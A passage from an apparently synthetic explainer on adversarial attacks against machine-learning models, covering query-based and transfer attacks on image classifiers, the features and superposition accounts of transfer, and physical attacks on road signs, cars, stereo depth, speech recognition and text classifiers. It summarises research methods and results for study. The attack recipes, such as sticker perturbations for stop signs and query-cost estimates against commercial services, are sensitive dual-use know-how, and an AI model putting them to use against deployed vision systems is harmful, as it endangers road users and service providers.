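The constant σ sets the size of the noise. The estimate shifts towards u if moving along u raises the score, and away from u if it lowers the score. The attacker averages over several noise images and takes an ordinary PGD step along the sign of the average.

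For the linear cat-or-truck classifier, with its 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and a budget of 8/255, random directions save queries mainly when the required shift is small. If an image has a score of 0.05, an attacker who measures one slope at a time, and moves each measured value by the full budget, has to measure about 160 values, which takes 320 queries. With random directions, 13 noise images (26 queries) give an estimate in which only about 52.6% of the signs are right, but that is enough to lower the score by 0.05 on average. An image with a score of 0.5 needs about half of the largest possible shift, and random directions then take about 3,050 queries, compared with about 3,200 for measuring one slope at a time.

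Undefended networks on large images are closer to the first case. Carlini and Wagner reached random ImageNet targets with changes averaging 0.006, and Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05. Within that limit, NES reached a random target class on Inception v3 for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that this was two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO needed. *NATTACK* (2019) found that NES was less dependable on some other networks, probably because its gradient estimates become unstable where a network's output isn't smooth.

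### Square Attack

Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search, which proposes a change, keeps it if the objective improves and otherwise discards it. Each proposal costs one query. With an L∞ budget, the attack runs as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value shifted by +ε or −ε at random.
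2. Choose a square at a random position, and choose +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel inside it.
3. Set the perturbation inside the square to those values and query the target.
4. Keep the new square if the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival has shrunk.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, including four times within the first 1,000. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 by 224 image, they are 50 pixels wide and the last are 3.

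Square Attack tries only changes of +ε or −ε because successful L∞ perturbations usually have almost every value at one of those extremes. It changes square patches because convolutional networks apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that such networks are especially sensitive to patches in which each colour channel moves in one direction. On ImageNet, the untargeted version needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous L∞ attack of this kind.

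"Square Attack" proves that random search converges to a point with zero gradient if the objective is smooth and the proposals meet certain conditions. The square-shaped proposals in the attack's L∞ version don't directly meet one of these conditions, so the evidence that the attack works comes mostly from experiments.

### When only part of the answer is visible

Some systems return scores only for the leading classes. A targeted attacker who starts from the original image then gets no score for the target class, because it is not on the list. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues instead started with a picture of the target class and alternated between pulling it towards the original image and raising the target's probability, so that the target stayed on the list. With only the top label and its probability visible, this succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used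 the method for the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels with scores that were not probabilities.

When the classifier returns no scores, the attacker can construct a substitute. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made many copies of the current image, added random noise to each, and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label. If it does so for 31 of 50 copies, the substitute score is 0.62. NES can then estimate the gradient of this score, but each score now takes 50 queries instead of one. The median number of queries rose to 2.7 million, and the attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images.

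### Walking along the decision boundary

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, uses only the target's predicted label. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as heavy noise, and moves towards the original in small steps. Each step combines a random move that keeps the distance to the original about the same with a short move towards the original. The attacker keeps the step if the image is still misclassified and otherwise tries another. The image soon reaches the decision boundary and then moves along it towards points closer to the original. From most queries, the attacker learns only whether one random step kept the image misclassified.

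*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gets more information from each label by combining the labels from many queries. Tiny random moves from a point on the boundary lead to the wrong label about half the time, so the labels show which side each move ended on. The attacker adds up the moves that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the correct one. The total is roughly perpendicular to the boundary and points into the region where the target errs. Further from the boundary, nearly all the labels would be the same and would give no information about direction.

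Each round of the attack starts with a binary search between the original and the misclassified image to find the boundary, halving the gap with each query. The attacker then uses the pooled labels to choose a direction, takes a step in that direction, and searches back towards the original. Suppose the boundary is a straight line 0.5 from the original, and the attacker is at a point on it 0.8 away from the original. A step of 0.4 straight out from the boundary, followed by the search back, reaches a boundary point 0.61 away. The next two rounds reduce the distance to 0.54 and then 0.51. Stepping away from the boundary helps because the line back to the original then crosses the boundary at a closer point.

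Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. According to *Back in Black* (2021), it also found smaller perturbations and succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack, including against MNIST defences when each attack had the same number of queries.

### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker who computes the perturbation on a surrogate needs no queries during the search. The surrogate may be a public network or one trained on the target's answers, though the latter can be a poor copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a surrogate whose training started from 150 CIFAR-10 images. FGSM perturbations computed on it caused the target to misclassify 76.1% of the time, but with a budget of 0.4, almost thirteen times the usual one. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, the success rate fell to 11.5%.

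A strong white-box attack often transfers badly because the search keeps fitting the image to details of the surrogate that other networks don't share. Three common remedies make the gradient depend less on those details.

Momentum averages over steps. The momentum iterative method keeps a running total of past gradients, each divided by the sum of its absolute entries, and steps along the sign of the total:

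g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

With μ = 1, a pixel value whose scaled slope is 0.3 at one step and −0.1 at the next has a total of 0.2, so it keeps moving up, whereas the plain iterative method would move it down at the second step.

Input diversity resizes the image at random and pads it to a fixed size before each gradient computation. Averaging over these versions of the image favours perturbations that work at more than one alignment. An ensemble attack combines the probabilities, logits or losses of several surrogate models and follows the gradient of the result.

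Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. In most tests the surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The victims were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and five defences. The table gives the percentage of images that each group misclassified, averaged over the networks in the group:

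| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| + momentum | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| + momentum and input diversity | 98.7 | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.8 |

The iterative method's success rate is 50 percentage points higher than FGSM's on the surrogate but lower on every group of unseen networks. Adding momentum raises its success rate on unseen networks above FGSM's. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines many image transformations with random perturbations. Attacking an ensemble of four convolutional surrogates with momentum raised the success rate on transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%.

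These figures come from a budget four times the usual one for ImageNet. They count every wrong label, including any that the victim would have given without an attack, which may be why an adversarially trained network's error rate was close to 40% under most attacks, weak or strong. Many of the recent methods compute several gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report this extra computation. They found that some newer attacks did no better than older ones that the newer attacks' designers had left out of their comparisons.

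Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) found in *OTI* that photographs with small objects and weak texture are easier to attack, so an attacker who is free to choose the photograph can pick an easy one without using any model.

### Why a chosen class is harder to transfer

Suppose a surrogate and its victim both give an image the logits (5, 3, 1), where the first class is correct and the third is the attacker's target. On the surrogate, the perturbation lowers the first logit by 4 and raises the third by 3, giving (1, 3, 4), so the targeted attack succeeds. If the victim's logits shift only 60% as much, they become (2.6, 3, 2.8). The victim then outputs the second class, so the perturbation succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one. With 1,000 classes, many more non-target classes could end up with the highest logit.

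In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten. Against the average transformer, the basic ensemble of four convolutional networks still reached the chosen class on only 0.6% of images, while its untargeted version caused errors on 54.4%.

Better methods have narrowed the gap on undefended networks. L2T learns which image transformations to combine as the attack runs. Using only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, it reached the target on an average of 77.6% of images across the seven unseen networks. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, yet it beat the specialised targeted methods that Wang and colleagues also tested. Its success rate was below 3% against four of the five defences. OPS did worse than L2T on undefended networks but reached the target on 45.2% of images for the adversarially trained network, where almost every other method stayed below 1%.

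Similar attacks also transfer between models that handle images and text together. Wang and colleagues attribute this to contrastive training, which places images and matching captions close together in a shared space. A perturbation that moves an image within one model's space may therefore move it similarly in another's.

### Surrogates that don't match the target

An attacker rarely knows the target's architecture. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, measured how much this matters for detectors of manipulated faces. They trained five detectors of different designs, all on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and fake faces, and attacked them with a budget of 9/255. PGD caused errors on 99.6% of images when the attacker used the target itself and on 89.8% when the surrogate had a different architecture. For FGSM, the rates were 71.7% and 56.5%.

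The rates were lower on a second collection, Celeb-DF-v2. Under PGD, the detectors misclassified 65.1% of its images when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target and 66.7% when it had a different one. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data. The experiment supports this only in part, since they trained both surrogates and targets on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF-v2. The detectors were also much less accurate on Celeb-DF-v2 even without an attack, so the attack probably didn't cause some of the errors there.

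Training on adversarial examples from several surrogates helped on familiar data. When training used PGD examples from all five architectures, the success rate of attacks from a different architecture fell from 68.7% to 14.4%, averaged over three kinds of attack. On the second collection, it fell only from 55.8% to 54.1%.

### The relabelling experiment

A perturbation computed on one network can fool another with different weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that this happens because both networks have learned the same fragile patterns from the data.

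Their theory defines a feature as any function f that maps an image to a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its agreement with the label, y · f(x), is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make it as low as possible. If the attacker can shift any feature by 0.5, a feature with an average agreement of 0.8 falls to 0.3 and is robust, while one with an average of 0.2 falls to −0.3 and is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds because it does not involve an attacker.

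To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network calls it a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Store the image with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

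The new network learned to classify real images from the perturbed ones, which it could not have done if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network. After training on images relabelled with randomly chosen classes, it classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after training on the original data. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with the relabelled data and 96.6% with the original data.

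In a second, harder version of the test, every dog gets the label "cat", and every other class has its own fixed replacement. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, although a network that learned from what people see would call real dogs cats and be wrong nearly every time.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues then linked the result to transfer. They trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The theory predicts this, but five architectures are a small sample.

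### Objections to the features account

Some of the accuracy might come from robust features, since a perturbation towards "cat" could add a trace of visibly catlike features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It cannot explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

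Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify real images. This supports the link between transfer and shared features, but it also means some adversarial examples are bugs of one network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples that don't come from these features "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights.

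Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, which predict the class well but are easy to alter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that accuracy on one task is not enough to show that non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones. A network should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and the paper concludes that it cannot.

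### The superposition account

The rival explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If a target feature overlaps by 0.3 with each of ten unrelated features, raising each of the ten by 0.1 adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3 to the target's reading, even if the target feature is absent.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, applied this to transfer. They built small networks that must compress, for example, seven classes into two numbers and then pick the class with the most evidence. In this artificial task, they could calculate both the correct answer after any perturbation and the best direction of attack. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated direction. When the network had as many dimensions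 as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

They then varied how the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. An attack exploits a particular pattern of overlaps, so it works on another network only if that network has a similar pattern.

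The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and measured the correlation between the overlaps among classes and each attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with ten dimensions, one per class. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, produced the same effect without a narrow layer. They claim superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. They report transfer rates only for the artificial task.

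The two accounts agree on much about transfer, including that similar data lead separately trained networks to similar weaknesses. They differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the feature and the permitted perturbations, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling experiment in line with the second account: a network can still learn from the perturbations because they activate overlapping combinations of useful features. None of their main experiments tests this interpretation, and the relabelling result alone doesn't show which account is right.

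### What hiding the scores gains

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues ran targeted attacks on one network with one budget and three levels of output, so their results put a rough price on each level. In 2018 the image-checking service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attacks would have cost:

| Visible output | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
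|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

An attacker who sees only the highest score needs about four times as many queries as one who sees every score. If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker needs about 230 times as many as with every score. The larger figure is for targeted attacks and partly reflects how inefficient the first label-only methods were, but even a much better method has to learn from labels that usually stay the same from one query to the next. The extra queries also give the provider more time to detect the attack, and millions of similar images from one account are easier to notice than a few thousand.

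Hiding a classifier's scores does not change its adversarial examples or protect it from attacks computed on a surrogate model. A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on their own machine and needs the target's answer only to check whether the attack worked. If any of several images would do, a modest success rate is enough. At 20% per image, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success and use ten queries.

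## Perturbations for physical objects, many inputs, speech and text

The attacks described so far alter one input and pass the altered values directly to the classifier. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls neither the camera's angle nor the light, so the same sticker has to work in many photographs. The losses and gradient steps can stay the same, but the attacker has to average the loss over many inputs or limit the perturbation in a different way.

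### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the classifier's label on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions:

‖δ‖_p ≤ ε  and  label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) for at least a chosen share of images x

Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If δ already changes an image's label, it moves to the next image. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition to δ that changes the label, adds it, and projects the result back into the budget. It repeats passes through the set until δ changes the labels of the chosen share of images.

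Suppose δ has two entries, a and b, each at most 0.1 in size. The first image changes label when a reaches 0.05, so δ becomes (0.05, 0). The second changes when b reaches 0.05, so δ becomes (0.05, 0.05). The third changes when a + b reaches 0.12, so the algorithm adds 0.01 to each entry, and (0.06, 0.06) now changes the label of all three. If a fourth image changes label only when a falls to −0.05, no single δ can change all four, because the first image requires a to be at least 0.05.

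On ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, with an L∞ budget of 10 brightness levels, and tested it on 50,000 other images. Across six networks, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of those images. For one network, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images. The perturbations also transferred between networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of the labels on each of the other five, though the lowest rate for any pair was 39.2%.

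These rates are the share of images whose label changed, including images that the network had mislabelled and the perturbation corrected. Subtracting the rates from 100% therefore does not give robust accuracy. The perturbation budget was also two and a half times the usual one for ImageNet.

Networks assigned most of the altered images to a few "dominant" classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many different images. Further training on images with universal perturbations helped only a little. On the most vulnerable network, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%.

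### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

A perturbation computed for one exact image often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the camera in the optimisation. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness, and let T be the range of transformations the attacker expects. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), solves

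maximise E_t[ ln p_target(t(x + δ)) ]  subject to  E_t[ d(t(x + δ), t(x)) ] < ε

E_t is the average over transformations drawn from T, and d measures the visible difference between two images. The attacker cannot compute this average exactly, so at each step they draw a batch of transformations, compute the gradient through each by the chain rule, and follow the mean gradient. AutoAttack averages gradients in the same way against randomised networks.

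For example, let a and b be two entries of δ, and let the attack succeed from the front or the side when the corresponding margin is positive:

front: −0.1 + 3a − b
side: −0.1 − a + 3b

With a budget of 0.1, an attacker who considers only the front view chooses (0.1, −0.1). The front margin is then 0.3, but the side margin is −0.5, so the attack fails from the side. Averaging the two gradients gives (1, 1), so an attacker who considers both views chooses (0.1, 0.1), which gives a margin of 0.1 from each. Fooling both views requires changes of just over 0.05, compared with just over 0.025 for the front view alone. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

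For a solid object, the attacker changes the texture (the colour pattern on its surface), and the transformation t renders a picture of the object in a random pose. In a simple renderer, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. If a picture pixel takes 70% of its colour from one texture pixel and 30% from its neighbour, its gradient is split between them in the same proportions. The weights depend on the pose, so the program has to recompute them for each new one. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses and saved computation by reusing up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

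They then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, after adding camera noise, lighting changes and printer colour errors to T. The target classes, chosen at random, were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They took 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints and classified them with Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the textures:

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
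|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network had classified ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* calls this perhaps the first work to put adversarial textures on complex three-dimensional shapes. Results from two objects give little evidence of how often the method works in general. The researchers tried 200 combinations of object and target in simulation, and the average success rate was 83.4%, though some combinations had much lower rates.

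### A patch that works in any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined the two averages. Their attacker replaces a small region of the picture completely and leaves the rest alone, so the limit applies to the area of the change and not to its size at each pixel. If A(p, x, l, t) is image x with patch p inserted at location l after a random rotation and scaling t, the attacker looks for

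maximise E_{x,l,t}[ ln p_target(A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Averaging over x makes the patch independent of the scene, so one person can compute it once and share it, and others can print it without knowing anything about neural networks.

In the best-known demonstration, the VGG16 classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also trained patches on four ImageNet networks and tested them on a fifth, where they worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster of the same size. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app it had not been trained against, but only when it filled a large part of the image.

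*Adversarial Patch* suggests that the patch exploits how the classification task is set up. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to pick the most prominent object, and the optimisation produces a patch more prominent than any real one. If so, a network that labels every object separately would find a "toaster" where the patch is and still find the banana. The paper does not test this prediction.

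### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted to alter a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They minimised

λ‖M·δ‖_p + printing penalty + E_i[ loss(x_i + T_i(M·δ), target) ]

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation off the background. The images x_i include synthetic variations as well as real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, because simulated changes may miss some physical effects. T_i moves and rotates the sticker to match the sign in each image.

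For each colour in the perturbation, the printing penalty multiplies together the distances to every colour the printer can produce, then adds up these products. If a printer had only black (0) and white (1), the penalty would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a mid-grey of 0.5, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a light grey of 0.9, and zero for pure white. To place the stickers, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured a few strong changes, and then put the mask where those changes were concentrated.

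They tested two classifiers that they had trained themselves, one on American signs and one on mostly German signs. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the driving tests, they filmed it with a phone on a moving car and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen speed limit:

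| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45°, the American classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame, as it had during optimisation. With partly random crops, the success rate of the black and white stickers fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. A car has to find the sign as well as classify it, and an earlier study of road signs had reported that then-current object detectors resisted such attacks. Eykholt and colleagues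 say that they later fooled a detector with an improved version of the attack.

### Tests on commercial cars

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide attacks on a car's vision system into those made through its data, its model or its input. A printed sign is an attack through the input, and the attacker usually has no access to the model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving conditions.

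Attacks succeeded much less often in later tests on more cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands. They recreated three published attacks, including the sticker method from Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two surrogate models to try to stop the car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph limit sign. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign recognition of one car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

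With only three runs, an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail every run in about a third of such tests. But three of the four cars also remembered a sign once they had recognised it, which may make hiding a sign from a car harder than fooling a classifier on most frames. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. These three cars still displayed the sign.

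If a car gets ten independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability each time will keep it hidden throughout on only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so a 10% success rate per chance would fool the car on about 65% of approaches. Successive views of a sign are not independent, so repeated chances change the success rates less than this calculation suggests. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the car's memory of signs it had already recognised, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

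Memory cannot explain all of the failed attacks, because every attack also failed on the one car without memory. The car that the attacks did fool had memory.

False signs have worked better, as we would expect from the argument about memory. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that look like logos or street art but that recognition systems classify as signs. In 97% of runs on two commercial cars, with ten passes per scenario, the display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the attack pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of ordinary signs. The attack pictures are not small perturbations of an existing sign, but the system's answer is still clearly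 wrong.

### What remains unproved about moving vehicles

Ma and colleagues produced unnecessary emergency stops in all ten trials, but only in a driving simulator. In tests with real cars, they and Wang's team recorded what the dashboard display showed. A wrong speed limit on the display does not establish that the car would brake or that the driver would obey it.

The driving tests were also slow. Eykholt and colleagues drove at up to 20 mph, and Wang's team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but less than two at 65 mph. At the higher speed, the camera captures far fewer images of the sign, with more motion blur. This could make it easier to hide a sign, because the attack has fewer chances to fail, but harder to get a false sign recognised. Wang's and Ma's teams also tested commercial cars only on sunny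 afternoons, not in rain or darkness.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an attack that alters the edges of road signs. It worked from various distances and angles, but the test signs were A4 printouts, much smaller than real signs, so those distances do not apply directly to full-size ones.

### Misjudged distance without a classifier

Cars and robots can also make vision errors that don't involve labels, such as misjudging distance. A stereo system estimates distance with two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point shifts between them. Nearby points shift more than distant ones.

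Suppose that, for one pair of cameras, the distance in metres is 70 divided by the shift in pixels. A point that shifts by 10 pixels is 7 metres away. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 6 and 14 pixels match just as well, which would place the surface 11.7 or 5 metres away.

The University of Florida's September 2026 announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, describes an attack that exploits this ambiguity. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a self-driving system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The attack alters a distance estimate rather than a classifier's label. An ordinary fence may cause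 the same error without an attacker, since it also has repeated stripes. The announcement gives no success rates or error sizes.

The pattern's design seems to matter. The Florida team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but *DepthVanish* (2025) found that simply repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect. In one example, the system estimated the distance to a patch 7 metres away as 7.1 metres.

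### Choosing what a speech recogniser writes

A speech recogniser outputs a sequence of characters, so an attacker who wants it to output a particular sentence needs a loss for the whole sequence. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an open system that divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives probabilities for the letters, the space and a blank. To get the text, it merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so many sequences of per-frame characters give the same phrase.

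The usual training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all these sequences:

loss = −ln Σ (probability of each frame sequence that gives the target phrase)

Suppose a recording has two frames and the target is "a". The probabilities of "a" and the blank are 0.6 and 0.3 in the first frame, and 0.5 and 0.4 in the second. Three sequences give "a": the letter twice (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), the letter then a blank (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), and a blank then the letter (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). Their probabilities sum to 0.69, so the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37.

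Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognition minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·loss while keeping the perturbation's loudest point below a limit, then lowers the limit and repeats until it can no longer find a solution. It computes gradients with respect to the individual sound samples, including through the step that turns sound into frequencies. They tried ten random wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings, and every attempt produced exactly the target transcription. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. This is roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking.

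CTC has the same weakness as cross-entropy in images, since it keeps pushing on letters that are already right. If the target is "call home" and the system already writes "call hope", only the "p" needs to change, but CTC strengthens every letter. The improved attack therefore takes the frame sequence that the first attack found and applies a margin loss to each frame:

max(max_{j≠t} y_j − y_t, 0)

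Here y_t is the score of the wanted character in that frame. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward failed attacks. Each frame has its own constant c, so one difficult sound doesn't force larger changes everywhere. The perturbation became quieter, at 38 decibels below the recording, but it works reliably only if the system picks the most likely character in each frame. Systems that compare whole phrases often produce a phrase close to the target instead of the target itself.

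One-step attacks could cause transcription errors but failed to produce chosen phrases. The loss fell at first along the gradient-sign direction, then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner take this as evidence that speech recognisers are much less linear than image classifiers. Making the system write nothing was easier than making it write a chosen phrase, and a perturbation more than 45 decibels quieter than the recording was enough to do it.

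The 2018 examples worked only as files and failed when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Averaging over random noise, as in EOT, made them survive added noise but required a perturbation about 10 decibels louder.

### Swapping characters in text

Text is difficult to perturb with gradients because characters are discrete, so an attacker can't change a letter slightly the way they can brighten a pixel. A text classifier typically receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that character's position and 0 everywhere else. An ordinary gradient step would turn the vector for "d" into something like 0.97 of a "d" and 0.03 of a "p", which doesn't correspond to any character. Large language models also process text as discrete units, so researchers who study their response to altered inputs face the same difficulty.

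The gradient still exists, and Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to choose between whole substitutions. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry of the vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

slope for b − slope for a

Suppose the slope of the loss at some position is 0.2 for the current character, "d", 1.1 for "P" and −0.3 for "x". Replacing "d" with "P" should then raise the loss by 0.9, and replacing it with "x" should lower it by 0.5. One forward and one backward pass give these estimates for every character at every position. Testing each swap directly in a 200-character text, with an alphabet of 70, would take 13,800 forward passes.

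A swap is a large change to the input, so the gradient's estimate of its effect can be wrong, and each swap affects which one is best next. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after every change and uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising altered texts at each step. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because all the later characters in the word move by one place. The number of swaps replaces the L0 norm.

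HotFlip made a news classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of texts. When the wrong label only had to exceed 50% confidence, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy in naming the topic was 87.49% on the original texts and 85.71% on the altered ones.

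Training on HotFlip's examples reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. The rate remained high partly because training used a faster version of the attack that made all its swaps at once, without the beam search.

Swapping whole words is harder because the correct label may change too. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar vector representations and the same part of speech, and excluded common words such as "the". With one or two swaps, they could fool a review classifier on only 41 texts, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one of them, replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier misclassify a negative review.

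## What it means when an attack fails

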